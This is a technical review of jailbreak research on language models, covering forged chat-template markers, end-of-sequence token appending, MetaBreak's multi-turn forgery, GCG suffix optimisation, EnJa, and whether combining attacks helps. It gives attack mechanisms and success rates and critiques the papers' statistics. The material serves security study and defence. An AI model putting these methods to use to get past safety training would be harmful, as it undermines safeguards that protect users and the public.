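Jiang and colleagues tried to fix the weakness in Vicuna, on average the most vulnerable model they tested. They applied their own attacks to 60% of the AdvBench requests, trained the model to refuse them, and tested it on the rest. After five passes through the training data, some attacks still succeeded about a third of the time. After 20 passes, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time under either judge.

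The model also became slightly less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant degradation and compare it to the difference between a large and a small Llama 2 model. The two other defences they tried cost about as much and protected less:

| Defence | MT-Bench score | Overflow with fixed opening |
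|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 98.5% / 89.4% |
| A reminder in the prompt to be responsible | 6.07 | 78.8% / 63.3% |
| SafeDecoding, which makes unsafe words less likely | 5.93 | 96.2% / 90.0% |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 6.02 | 1.9% / 1.9% |

But the training results were unstable. When Jiang and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions, five passes over one mixture raised the MT-Bench score to 6.36, and the fixed opening worked on about a fifth of requests. After 20 passes over the same mixture, the model was both less useful and less safe, with an MT-Bench score of only 5.26 and the fixed opening working on 50.6% of requests under Llama Guard 2. The fall of 0.26 points in one run is therefore a rough estimate of how much usefulness the training takes away. The model was tested on new requests but with attacks it had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection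 extends to other forgeries.

### End-of-sequence tokens

A special token can also affect a model without marking a new speaker. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) appended end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops, to harmful requests. They found that safety-trained models represent harmful and harmless requests differently, and that the added tokens moved a harmful request towards the harmless side. The tokens also received little of the model's attention, so its answer could still address the request. A GCG suffix, by contrast, can receive so much attention that the answer is about the suffix.

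The cleanest test was with GCG, because Yu and colleagues gave the versions with and without special tokens the same optimisation budget and ran each three times. They used 128 AdvBench questions and counted an attack as successful only if phrase matching and ChatGPT both classified it that way. The tokens raised GCG's success rate on all eight models in the main results. The gain was over 30 points on two Llama 2 models, but only 1.8 on a Vicuna model where GCG already worked well. For GPTFuzzer, the gain was over 20 points on the smaller Llama 2 model and marginal on four others.

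The tokens also seemed to work alone, but this comparison was less fair. On Vicuna-7B, success rose from 0% for a plain request to 71.1% with the tokens. The plain request had one attempt, whereas Yu and colleagues tried 19 versions with different numbers of tokens and counted a success if any of them worked. If the versions were independent, each would need to work only 6.3% of the time for at least one to work 71.1% of the time. On Llama 3, at least one of the 19 versions worked for only 5.5% of requests.

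On the same Vicuna model, a prompt that asks for an affirmative opening worked on 3.1% of requests. Adding the tokens raised its success rate to 67.2%, slightly below the rate for the tokens alone, so nearly all of the combination's success came from the tokens.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have the same effect. With GPTFuzzer on a small Gemma model, end-of-sequence tokens helped most and two other special tokens helped somewhat, but a padding token, common words and rare words didn't help. This suggests the token's learned role matters, at least on that model. The attacker doesn't need to control the whole template, but the typed text has to reach the model as the reserved token. Yu and colleagues note that commercial services can filter out special tokens and that OpenAI reportedly did so in ChatGPT, so the attack mainly concerns open models.

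### Markers inside example conversations

In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used special tokens to strengthen a few-shot attack. The attack precedes the real request with a handful of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, to get the model to continue the pattern. Without the special tokens, the examples worked on some models but almost never on Llama-2-7B.

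Zheng and colleagues inserted the target model's turn marker into the examples. They expected the model to associate the marker with the start of an answer and, after repeatedly seeing harmful text follow it, to produce harmful text there itself. They also searched a collection of examples for those that made the desired first word of the reply most likely. The full method succeeded on more than 80% of requests to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and usually more than 95%.

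That headline figure comes from using the markers and the search together, so the rise from near zero isn't due to the markers alone. The attacker can work entirely inside a user message without changing the template, but the search needs the model's scores for possible next tokens, which anyone running an open model can read.

### TemplateFuzz

*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for harmful templates and tested newer models. Its program adapts fuzzing, which finds software bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. It repeatedly changes the system message, earlier conversation turns, role names, markers and the start of the reply, and keeps changes that raise the attack success rate without making the model much worse at ordinary questions.

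Across twelve open models, the best template for each model averaged an ASR of 90.5% on AdvBench. The 98.2% in the abstract is a pooled rate for five templates. Both figures are for an attacker who can replace the model's template.

Shen and colleagues also retested ChatBug. Removing the markers gave an ASR of 67.1% on Llama-3-8B, close to the 65.4% that Jiang and colleagues had found by phrase matching. The ASR was much lower on two newer models, at 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.5% on Qwen3-8B. Removing the markers also reduced Llama-3-8B's multiple-choice accuracy by 30.2% and often made the model repeat itself. The best TemplateFuzz templates reduced accuracy by at most 2.75% on the six models in that comparison.

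On Llama-2-7B, Shen and colleagues tried each kind of change separately, running 100 rounds of search for each:

| What the program could change | ASR of the best template |
|---|---|
| System message | 28.8% |
| Earlier conversation turns | 60.4% |
| Role names | 27.3% |
| Markers | 55.2% |
| Start of the reply | 55.6% |
| All five | 95.6% |

They attribute the last figure to synergy. But if the five attacks were independent, trying them in turn at their individual success rates would succeed 95.9% of the time, which is about as often as the combined template does. The template beats five separate attempts only if the attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, which is likely but can't be confirmed from these rates.

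The highest rates are probably somewhat inflated. The program judged replies by checking them against a list of phrases, which recognised 92.7% of the real successes in a sample that people had labelled. At that rate, even an attack that always worked should score about 93%, yet the best template scored 99.0% on one Gemma model. Because the search keeps whatever the phrase list counts as a success, it will tend to find replies that match the list, whether or not the attack really worked.

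Shen and colleagues also tested five commercial models whose templates users can't replace. Where possible, they developed altered templates on open models from the same families, then put them into ordinary prompts. The best single template worked on 55% of 100 requests on GPT-4, 69% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 40% on Qwen-Plus, 51% on DeepSeek-Chat and 100% on DeepSeek-Reasoner, an average of 63%. Their reported average of 90% again pools five templates. The injected text could include hostile system messages and invented conversations as well as markers, so these rates don't isolate the markers' effect.

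## Retests behind real serving software, and when combining helps

In 2024, Zhou et al. and Jiang et al. reported that an affirmative opening to the model's reply, whether forged or written in directly, often turned a refusal into compliance. Someone attacking a hosted service controls much less of the prompt, because the service places the attacker's text inside its own template, which can undo the forgery. In *MetaBreak* (October 2025), Zhu et al. retested both attacks behind ordinary serving software and added one designed to survive the template.

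### How the server's template breaks a forged turn

Suppose a model refuses to explain card tricks. An attacker sends a question about one, followed by a forged assistant marker and the words "Sure, the trick works like this". If the prompt ended there, the model would continue from those words as if it had already begun to answer. But the server puts a user marker before the message and a real assistant marker after it, so the forged assistant turn breaks off after "like this" and a second one begins. The model then starts a new reply instead of continuing the forged one, and it can refuse.

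The prompt also contains two assistant turns in a row, which a model may never have seen because the user and assistant alternate in training conversations. MetaBreak adds short examples of a reply that runs across several assistant turns. The server's marker then fits the pattern in those examples, and the model continues the forged answer.

Appending end-of-sequence tokens is a special-token attack that doesn't need a forged turn, so the server's template probably disrupts it less. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (USENIX Security 2025) revisited this attack and found that it raised the success of eight jailbreaks across 16 open models. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen did not filter the tokens out.

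### The retest on four open models

Zhu and colleagues ran four models without any content filter in Ollama, a popular program for serving open models. They tested the models on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, ten for each of 44 topics, and scored the replies with the benchmark's judge model, which counts a reply as a success only if it substantially does what the request asked. The last column gives the success rate for an attacker who runs the model and forces its reply to begin affirmatively.

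| Model | Direct request | Virtual Context | ChatBug, overflow | ChatBug, altered markers | MetaBreak | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 32.3% | 31.1% | 37.7% | 37.0% | 45.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10.2% | 19.3% | 10.2% | 8.9% | 45.5% | 54.8% |
| Phi-4 | 37.7% | 58.6% | 37.7% | 24.3% | 69.8% | 68.6% |
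| Average | 28.0% | 34.7% | 29.0% | 25.6% | 62.0% | 66.3% |

The older attacks did little better than asking directly. Virtual Context raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points on average, mostly on Phi-4. MetaBreak came within about four points of the forced opening, so these models were still vulnerable to an affirmative opening if an attacker could insert it in the right place.

The direct requests succeeded unusually often because SORRY-Bench includes mild requests, such as drafting a lease or writing a Facebook post that promotes a religion. Llama-3.3 answered every direct request on religion. MetaBreak's advantage over the other methods was also concentrated in tasks like advertising copy and legal documents, so its 62.0% success rate doesn't mean it extracted dangerous information that often.

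### Whether the retest was fair to the older attacks

Zhou and colleagues describe only the plain forged opening in the main text of the Virtual Context paper. They leave the detailed settings to an appendix, where the example also disguises the spelling and asks the model to restore it. Zhu and colleagues copied that example, so they seem to have tested what Zhou and colleagues actually used.

However, the disguise complicates the result, because the model has to restore the text, including the marker, before the forged turn can work. Zhu and colleagues read the replies to 44 requests on each model. Qwen-2.5 refused or failed to restore the text in 90.9% of cases and Gemma-2 in 81.8%, so on these two models the attack usually failed before the forged turn could take effect. Llama-3.3 restored the text 88.6% of the time but never treated the opening as its own words. Only Phi-4 regularly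 treated it that way, in about half of the cases.

The overflow attack from ChatBug is a cleaner test of the server's template because it has the same structure without the disguise. It scored 29.0%, one point above direct requests. Jiang and colleagues had assumed an attacker who could write in the real assistant turn, whereas Zhu and colleagues put the text inside a user message. The low score shows that the attack fails without that access, which doesn't contradict the original result. The forced openings show that an attacker with that access still succeeds.

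The version of ChatBug with altered markers was run through an interface that accepts a raw prompt, as the attack requires, but it still did slightly worse than direct requests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that altered markers may no longer mislead more advanced models, because developers have trained those models extensively on their templates.

The server's template doesn't explain the whole drop since 2024, because Zhou and colleagues also tested through a hosted service and reported that the forged opening alone succeeded 74.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 43.3% on GPT-4. Their phrase matching was much more lenient than SORRY-Bench's judge. The models and requests also differed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

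### What the special tokens contribute

To test whether MetaBreak depends on the markers, Zhu and colleagues replaced each one with a random ordinary token and kept the rest of the prompt. Average success fell from 62.0% to 28.6%, about the same as for direct requests. It fell by 49.6 points on Llama-3.3 and by 10.9 on Qwen-2.5, where MetaBreak had raised success less. The examples and the affirmative opening therefore barely raise success without something that works as a turn boundary.

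A random replacement changes both the marker's text and its id, so this test can't separate their effects. In another of their experiments, ordinary tokens whose vectors were close to the markers' vectors worked about as well as the real markers. Using slightly less similar tokens lowered success by 33.9 points on Phi-4. The spelling of the substitutes had nothing to do with turns, so the vector must have produced most of the effect. Zhan and colleagues found the same for prompt injection on Llama-3.1-8B, and this result extends their finding to jailbreaks.

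Zhu and colleagues also got many of their prompts past separate models that screen what users send.

### A manual check of the judge

Zhu and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions for each method by hand, 25 successes and 25 failures. If the judge reports a rate R, a share T of its successes are real, and a share M of its failures are successes that it missed, then

corrected ASR = R × T + (1 − R) × M

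Applying this to their figures gives:

| Method | Reported ASR | Successes that were real | Failures that were missed successes | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBreak | 62.0% | 84% | 20% | 59.7% |
| GPTFuzzer | 61.6% | 80% | 8% | 52.4% |
| PAP | 56.8% | 60% | 0% | 34.1% |
| Virtual Context | 34.7% | 76% | 0% | 26.4% |
| ChatBug, altered markers | 25.6% | 100% | 0% | 25.6% |
| ChatBug, overflow | 29.0% | 80% | 0% | 23.2% |

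The judge slightly overestimates MetaBreak's success rate. Zhu and colleagues conclude the opposite because 20% of the replies it marked as failures were actually successes, while only 16% of those it marked as successes were actually failures. But it marked more replies as successes than as failures, so in every 100 replies it would wrongly accept about ten and miss about eight successes.

The correction matters most for PAP, because its persuasive rewriting often made the request less offensive and the model answered the milder version. With only 25 replies in each group, PAP's true rate could be from about 23% to 44%. Even so, MetaBreak's lead over PAP is probably much larger than the five percentage points in the reported rates.

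The judge missed some of MetaBreak's successes because the model gave harmful content and then ended with a refusal. The most common failure, seen in 38.9% of 190 failed attempts, was that the model accepted the forged opening but continued with something harmless. In the card trick example, it might follow "Sure, the trick works like this" with advice on respecting magicians' secrets.

### MetaBreak combined with PAP and GPTFuzzer

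Zhu and colleagues then put PAP's rewritten requests inside MetaBreak's forged conversation. The average success rate was 81.1%, compared with 56.8% for PAP alone and 62.0% for MetaBreak alone. They describe the two methods as working synergistically. The table compares the combination with the pooled rate, under two assumptions about how far the successes of the two methods overlap:

| Model | MetaBreak | PAP | Both in one prompt | Tried separately, if independent | Tried separately, if easy requests overlap |
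|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3% | 60.9% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 45.2% | 71.1% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 45.5% | 42.0% | 69.1% | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| Phi-4 | 69.8% | 53.0% | 86.8% | 85.8% | 77.2% |
| Average | 62.0% | 56.8% | 81.1% | 83.3% | 77.8% |

If the methods succeed independently of each other, combining them works about as well as trying them separately on three of the models, but on Llama-3.3 the combination's success rate is ten points lower. Differences of about one point could easily be due to chance, which can move each rate by three to five points with 440 requests.

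Independence means that PAP is equally likely to succeed on a request whether or not MetaBreak does. That is unlikely, since the models answered 28.0% of the requests without any jailbreak, and both methods probably succeed on most of those. The last column assumes that both methods always succeed on those requests and are independent on the rest. On that assumption, the combination beats separate attempts by about 4 to 10 points on three models. Whether there is any synergy on those models therefore depends on how often both methods succeed on the same requests, which Zhu and colleagues don't report.

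On Llama-3.3, MetaBreak alone succeeded on 87.3% of requests, so trying it and PAP separately must succeed on at least that many, however much their successes overlap. Combining them succeeded on 85.0%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of synergy.

Adding MetaBreak to GPTFuzzer raised the average attack success rate from 61.6% to 81.8%. If the two methods succeeded independently, at least one would succeed 86.4% of the time on average. The combination beat the expected rate for the model by 3.9 points on Qwen-2.5 and 2.3 on Gemma-2, but fell short by 14.1 points on Llama-3.3 and 10.9 on Phi-4. On Llama-3.3 and Phi-4, it also did slightly worse than MetaBreak alone. Zhu and colleagues claim that combining always beats each method alone, but this is wrong for three of the eight combinations in their results, including these two.

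*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends counting the requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, and reporting that pooled rate beside the best single variant's rate, because variants may succeed on different requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing attacks with equal numbers of replies, which here would mean sending the combined prompt twice.

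The manual check of the judge didn't cover the combinations. Since the combined prompts use PAP's rewritten requests, the judge may have accepted answers to softened questions there too.

### The same combinations on public services

Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests on five chatbots hosted by Poe and HuggingChat, neither of which removed typed markers, and on two commercial models. The "separately" columns again assume independence:

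| Model | MetaBreak | With PAP | Separately | With GPTFuzzer | Separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94.1% | 79.8% | 97.3% | 78.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 50.7% | 82.7% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47.5% | 66.4% | 68.1% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 | 39.8% | 79.5% | 65.7% | 57.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.8% | 78.6% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.5% | 75.0% | 85.5% | 35.9% | 67.5% |
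| Claude Opus 4 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 74.8% | 50.5% | 68.1% |

Only 3 of the 14 combinations beat separate attempts. The clear case is PAP on Phi-4, which gained 13.8 points over the pooled rate. Four combinations did worse than MetaBreak alone, and on Llama-3.1-405B the loss was 14 to 16 points, far more than chance would produce.

Zhu and colleagues describe these results as consistent with those from the laboratory, and the averages are close (59.8% for MetaBreak, against 62.0% in the laboratory). But MetaBreak's success rate fell from 69.8% to 39.8% on Phi-4, and from 87.3% to 71.8% on Llama-3.3. They ran some models locally in compressed form, but not Phi-4, so compression doesn't explain the larger fall.

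Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both now superseded, through interfaces that let developers label messages as the assistant's. They used those labels and let the service add the markers, so the results don't show whether typed markers work on these models. Ordinary users of the companies' chatbots can't label messages this way.

### Two reasons safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates most of these attacks, gives the best-known explanation of why combining attacks can help. It distinguishes two ways safety training fails.

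Wei and colleagues call the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. For example, the attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful opening. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions like this one, and once the model has written the opening, it is unlikely to refuse the request. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin with such an opening, it complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when they asked it to begin with "Hello!".

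The second failure is mismatched generalisation. General training teaches a model to read many kinds of text, but its safety training covers far fewer. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but had probably never learned to refuse harmful ones in that form. Encoding only the request worked on 9% of requests and asking only for an encoded answer worked on 6%, but doing both worked on 34%. Trying the two separately would have worked on at most about 15%, and only if they never succeeded on the same request. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model can still stop itself if it writes its answer in plain text.

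An attack that exploits both failures might succeed where neither part does. Wei and colleagues tested this by combining an affirmative opening, a set of rules against typical refusal phrases, and Base64:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative opening | 22% | 0% |
| Rules against refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| All three in one prompt | 56% | 66% |
| All three tried separately, if independent | 61% | 48% |

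On Claude, the combination beat the 54% that separate attempts would reach if no two succeeded on the same request, which is good evidence of synergy for a test with only 32 requests. On GPT-4, it roughly matched the success rate expected from independent attempts. Larger combinations did better on GPT-4, where the best reached 94%, but on Claude the last additions lowered success from 84% to 81%, a difference of one request.

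Wei and colleagues also recorded whether any of several attacks worked on each request, so the measured pooled rate can be compared with the formula. They tried three attacks on a second set of 317 requests. On GPT-4, the attacks succeeded on 93%, 86% and 86% of requests. If they were independent, all three would be expected to fail together on fewer than one request. They all failed on 4%, or about 13 requests, so some requests were hard for every attack. On Claude, where one of the three attacks never worked, at least one attack succeeded on 99% of requests, as independence predicts.

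### Whether adding more parts helps

Attackers combine techniques in practice. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators found more than one technique in most of the jailbreak conversations they labelled. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic assembled, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, range from single techniques to combinations of many. But a popular combination isn't necessarily more effective than the individual techniques in it.

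In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) wrote a small programming language in which each jailbreak is a chain of text transformations, and had a language model propose new chains based on earlier successes. Across 10,460 generated attacks on six models, the average success rate generally rose with the number of steps. This supports the idea that combining helps, but the search favoured whatever had worked before, so the longer chains may have been better for other reasons. They also scored each chain on only a handful of requests and didn't compare it with its individual steps tested alone.

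An attack chain tuned to one model was also rarely as effective on another, and chains that differed only slightly could have very different success rates. The steps probably don't each add a fixed amount to the success rate.

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple techniques on the 520 AdvBench requests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model. To pass, a pair had to leave both changes visible in the final prompt and succeed more often than either technique alone. Only a small fraction passed. Even fewer would pass if they had to beat the pooled rate, which is harder than beating the better technique. Because the study tried every pair instead of searching for good ones, its result is a better guide to what happens when someone combines two techniques without knowing in advance that they work well together.

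In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026), one framing device alone succeeded against gpt-oss-20b in one of seven categories of harmful request (14.3%). Adding a demand that the model assess its own answer raised the total to five categories (71.4%), and adding an expert role as well left it at five. Shida and colleagues believe that several tasks at once overload the model's safety reasoning, but they didn't measure any overload. They also don't report how the self-assessment demand did alone, so it may account for most of the gain.

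### How parts get in each other's way

One technique can cancel another. For example, if the first step translates a question into Welsh and the second rewrites it as persuasive English, the translation is lost. Bugnot and colleagues therefore checked that both changes survived, because otherwise they would have been testing only a single attack.

A combination can also be too hard for the model to follow. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't understand Base64, and 91% of its replies to the encoded requests were neither refusals nor answers. The combinations that worked well on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while a plain role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that more capable models can be open to attacks that weaker ones can't understand.

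Adding a technique that developers have trained against may make a model more likely to refuse a prompt. Claude v1.3 refused nearly every harmful request that came with a role-play prompt, and even refused a harmless control request presented the same way. Adding role-play to an attack that worked on that model would probably have made it work less often.

Finally, the extra text can change the question. When Zhu and colleagues asked for a lease for a house in New Jersey, Llama-3.3 wrote one under MetaBreak but explained how to write one under GPTFuzzer. GPTFuzzer and PAP surround or rewrite a request to hide its purpose, so the model may answer something other than what the user asked, while MetaBreak leaves the request unchanged. This probably explains the losses on the Llama models, where MetaBreak alone already succeeded so often that the added wording could raise success only slightly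 and could still spoil an answer.

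## Hiding a request and adding an optimised suffix

EnJa, a jailbreak published in August 2024, rewrites a request to hide its purpose and then adds an adversarial suffix. The suffix comes from a modified version of GCG, the baseline in several of the experiments described earlier. EnJa's designers expected each technique to make up for the other's weaknesses, since a disguised request is quick to write but often fails on well-trained models, while a suffix can be tailored to one model but takes a long search to find.

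### How GCG finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker picks an affirmative opening y, such as "Sure, here is how the card trick works", and searches for a suffix s that makes the model likely to begin its reply to request x with those words. The search tries to minimise a loss, the negative log-probability of the opening:

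L(s) = −log P(y | x, s) = −[log P(y₁ | x, s) + log P(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + …]

If the model gives the whole opening a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9. A suffix that raises that probability to one half lowers the loss to 0.69.

The target opening repeats the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone a likely opening by changing the request. For example, a suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke" would make the model likely to say "Sure" and then tell a joke.

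Programs usually minimise a loss by following its gradient in small steps, but a token can't change by a small step. It can only be swapped for another token. GCG therefore uses the gradient as a rough guide. Let g hold one number for each token in the vocabulary, giving the slope of the loss in that token's direction at one position in the suffix. Swapping token a for token b then changes the loss by roughly

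g_b − g_a

This estimate is accurate for a tiny move from a towards b, but a swap moves all the way to b, so the real change may be quite different. Testing every swap would be too slow, because a suffix of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 320,000 single swaps. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.

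The gradient may not help much in choosing which tokens to swap. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tried random swaps instead of gradient-guided ones, still keeping whichever lowered the loss most. On two AgentDojo task suites, the random version hijacked Qwen3-4B about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the gradient version.

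GCG has three practical weaknesses. First, it is slow. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, report that the standard search takes tens of minutes per request, and Hofer and colleagues needed about 22 hours on a high-end processor to produce one text meant to work across many tasks. Second, the suffix is usually unreadable, which makes it easier to detect. In Zhang and Wei's tests on Vicuna, a filter that rejects improbable text cut GCG's ASR from 72.7% to 28.0%, but their own variant's only from 86.1% to 76.0%. Third, the loss covers only the opening of the response, so a model may write "Sure, here is how the card trick works" and then refuse in the next sentence.

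### What a suffix does to the model's attention

Attention lets each token in a language model take in information from earlier ones. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how GCG suffixes affect it. They made 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request, for a small Gemma 2 model and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

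They then took successful jailbreaks and blocked information in the suffix from reaching different later parts of the text. Almost every jailbreak failed when they blocked it from reaching the template tokens just before the reply. Those tokens include the assistant header, where *Any-Depth Alignment* found the model's assessment of harm unusually clear.

To test whether the jailbreaks had failed only because the model no longer began with "Sure", Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the affirmative opening themselves and blocked the same route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. A suffix therefore also affects whether the model carries on after agreeing, even though GCG optimises it only to produce the affirmative opening.

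To measure a suffix's influence, they calculated how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. Let yᵢ be the vector that token i contributes through attention in one layer of the model, and y the sum of all these vectors. The dominance of a group of tokens T is

D(T) = ⟨Σ yᵢ over i in T, y⟩ / ‖y‖²

The brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how much the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total. The scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other added text, including hand-written jailbreak instructions. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced one example layer by layer and found that the request's contribution almost disappeared.

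Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer with the strongest link. The pattern held among prompts the model had refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success. Interventions give better evidence that dominance causes success. When the researchers weakened the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on the Gemma model, 16% on a Qwen2.5 model and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most 2.2 points. All three models are small, and Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't study suffixes attached to disguised requests.

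This result gives a reason to doubt that concealment and a suffix always complement each other. If a suffix already keeps the request from influencing the start of the reply, rewriting the request to look innocent may be redundant. But most suffixes in the experiment worked on only a small share of requests, so concealment could still help with many others.

### The three parts of EnJa

*EnJa* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives each part of the prompt a separate function. To conceal the request, Vicuna-13B, a model with weak safety training, rewrites the request as a story or a role. A question about a card trick might become a scene in which an old magician trains an apprentice. Vicuna also answers its rewritten version and checks that the new wording still asks for the same thing, because PAIR's repeated rewriting often drifts away from the original request.

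A fixed connecting passage follows, with instructions for the model to disregard its restrictions and begin its reply with an agreement and the first words of Vicuna's answer. These instructions are therefore a jailbreak technique in their own right, similar to those that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 in 2023.

The suffix comes last and makes that opening more likely. Zhang and colleagues changed GCG's search so that it works on more than one suffix at a time and starts from a suffix that has already worked. Their version also penalises refusal phrases later in the reply, so that the model is less likely to agree and then refuse.

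They tested the result on a widely used selection of 50 AdvBench requests:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 86% | 88% | 64% | 38% |
| PAIR | 97% | 95% | 27% | 13% |
| GPTFuzzer | 93% | 94% | 31% | 41% |
| EnJa | 98% | 98% | 94% | 88% |

Almost any attack works on the Vicuna models, so the comparison depends on the Llama models, where EnJa leads by 30 points on the smaller model and 47 on the larger.

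### Whether the comparison is fair

Zhang and colleagues ran GCG themselves but copied the figures for PAIR and GPTFuzzer, because running those methods would have cost several hundred dollars. The copied figures come from *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and describes its test set only as AdvBench. An EnJa reply counted as a success only if it contained no refusal phrase and a small trained classifier labelled it harmful. PAIR and GPTFuzzer might have scored higher or lower under those rules.

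EnJa's large lead on Llama-2-13B is only over the three methods in its comparison table. The *EasyJailbreak* results include several single methods that the table omits. CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and supplies code to decode it, reached 80% attack success on Llama-2-7B. Cipher, which also encodes the request, reached 90% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 88% for EnJa. The two results come from different judges, so the two-point difference is not meaningful.

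EnJa's GCG baseline looks reasonable by comparison. Its 64% success rate on Llama 2 is on the high side of published GCG results, which vary widely. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports 2%. Zhou and colleagues measured 46% in *EasyJailbreak*. Zou and colleagues measured 56% with a separate suffix for each request and 84% with one shared suffix on new requests.

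### How much the suffix contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of EnJa one at a time on Llama-2-7B. Taking out the connecting passage did the most damage, cutting ASR from 94% to 44%. They also removed Vicuna's suggested answer and each of the changes to the search, and every removal lowered the success rate. None of these tests removed the suffix altogether, and none used the original request in place of the disguised one. The known results for the main parts are:

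| Request | Connecting passage | Suffix | ASR on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Standard GCG | 64% |
| Disguised | No | Modified GCG | 44% |
| Disguised | Yes | Modified GCG | 94% |
| Disguised | Yes | None | Not tested |
| Original | Yes | Modified GCG | Not tested |

The suffix could account for nearly all of the 94% or very little of it, depending on how often the disguised request and the passage succeed without it. The long search for a suffix would hardly be worth running if they reached 90% on their own, but the suffix would be essential if they reached only 5%.

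The 44% is also lower than the 64% for ordinary GCG on undisguised requests. With 50 requests each, a gap of 20 points is about the most that chance would normally produce, so concealing the request may not have lowered the success rate. But there is no sign in these results that concealment helps a suffix when the passage is missing.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested a similar attack that shows more clearly what a suffix can add. They put the same 50 requests into a long set of instructions that demands an affirmative opening, then searched for a suffix without using gradients. On Llama-2-7B, the instructions alone never worked. Adding a suffix raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no suffix,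 because the instructions alone reached 100%.

So a suffix can be essential on one model and useless on another. EnJa's suffix probably matters on Llama-2-7B, since EnJa, like Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, demands an affirmative opening and starts from a suffix that worked before. How much it matters is a guess, because the two attacks use different instructions and Andriushchenko and colleagues did not disguise the request.

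### Two later combinations

Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, added optimised text to two ways of disguising a request. One is PAIR. The other is WordGame, which replaces the sensitive words with a guessing game and gives the model hints. They used SORRY-Bench and two judges. In each cell, the first figure is the ASR according to Llama Guard and the second is the ASR according to SORRY-Bench's own judge:

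| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.0% / 75.8% | 9.4% / 31.4% | 23.0% / 58.4% |
| PAIR with GCG | 78.0% / 87.4% | 24.0% / 24.2% | 79.0% / 91.6% |
| WordGame | 66.0% / 83.2% | 37.8% / 56.6% | 39.6% / 82.0% |
| WordGame with GCG | 65.7% / 84.0% | 37.4% / 56.8% | 39.1% / 80.4% |

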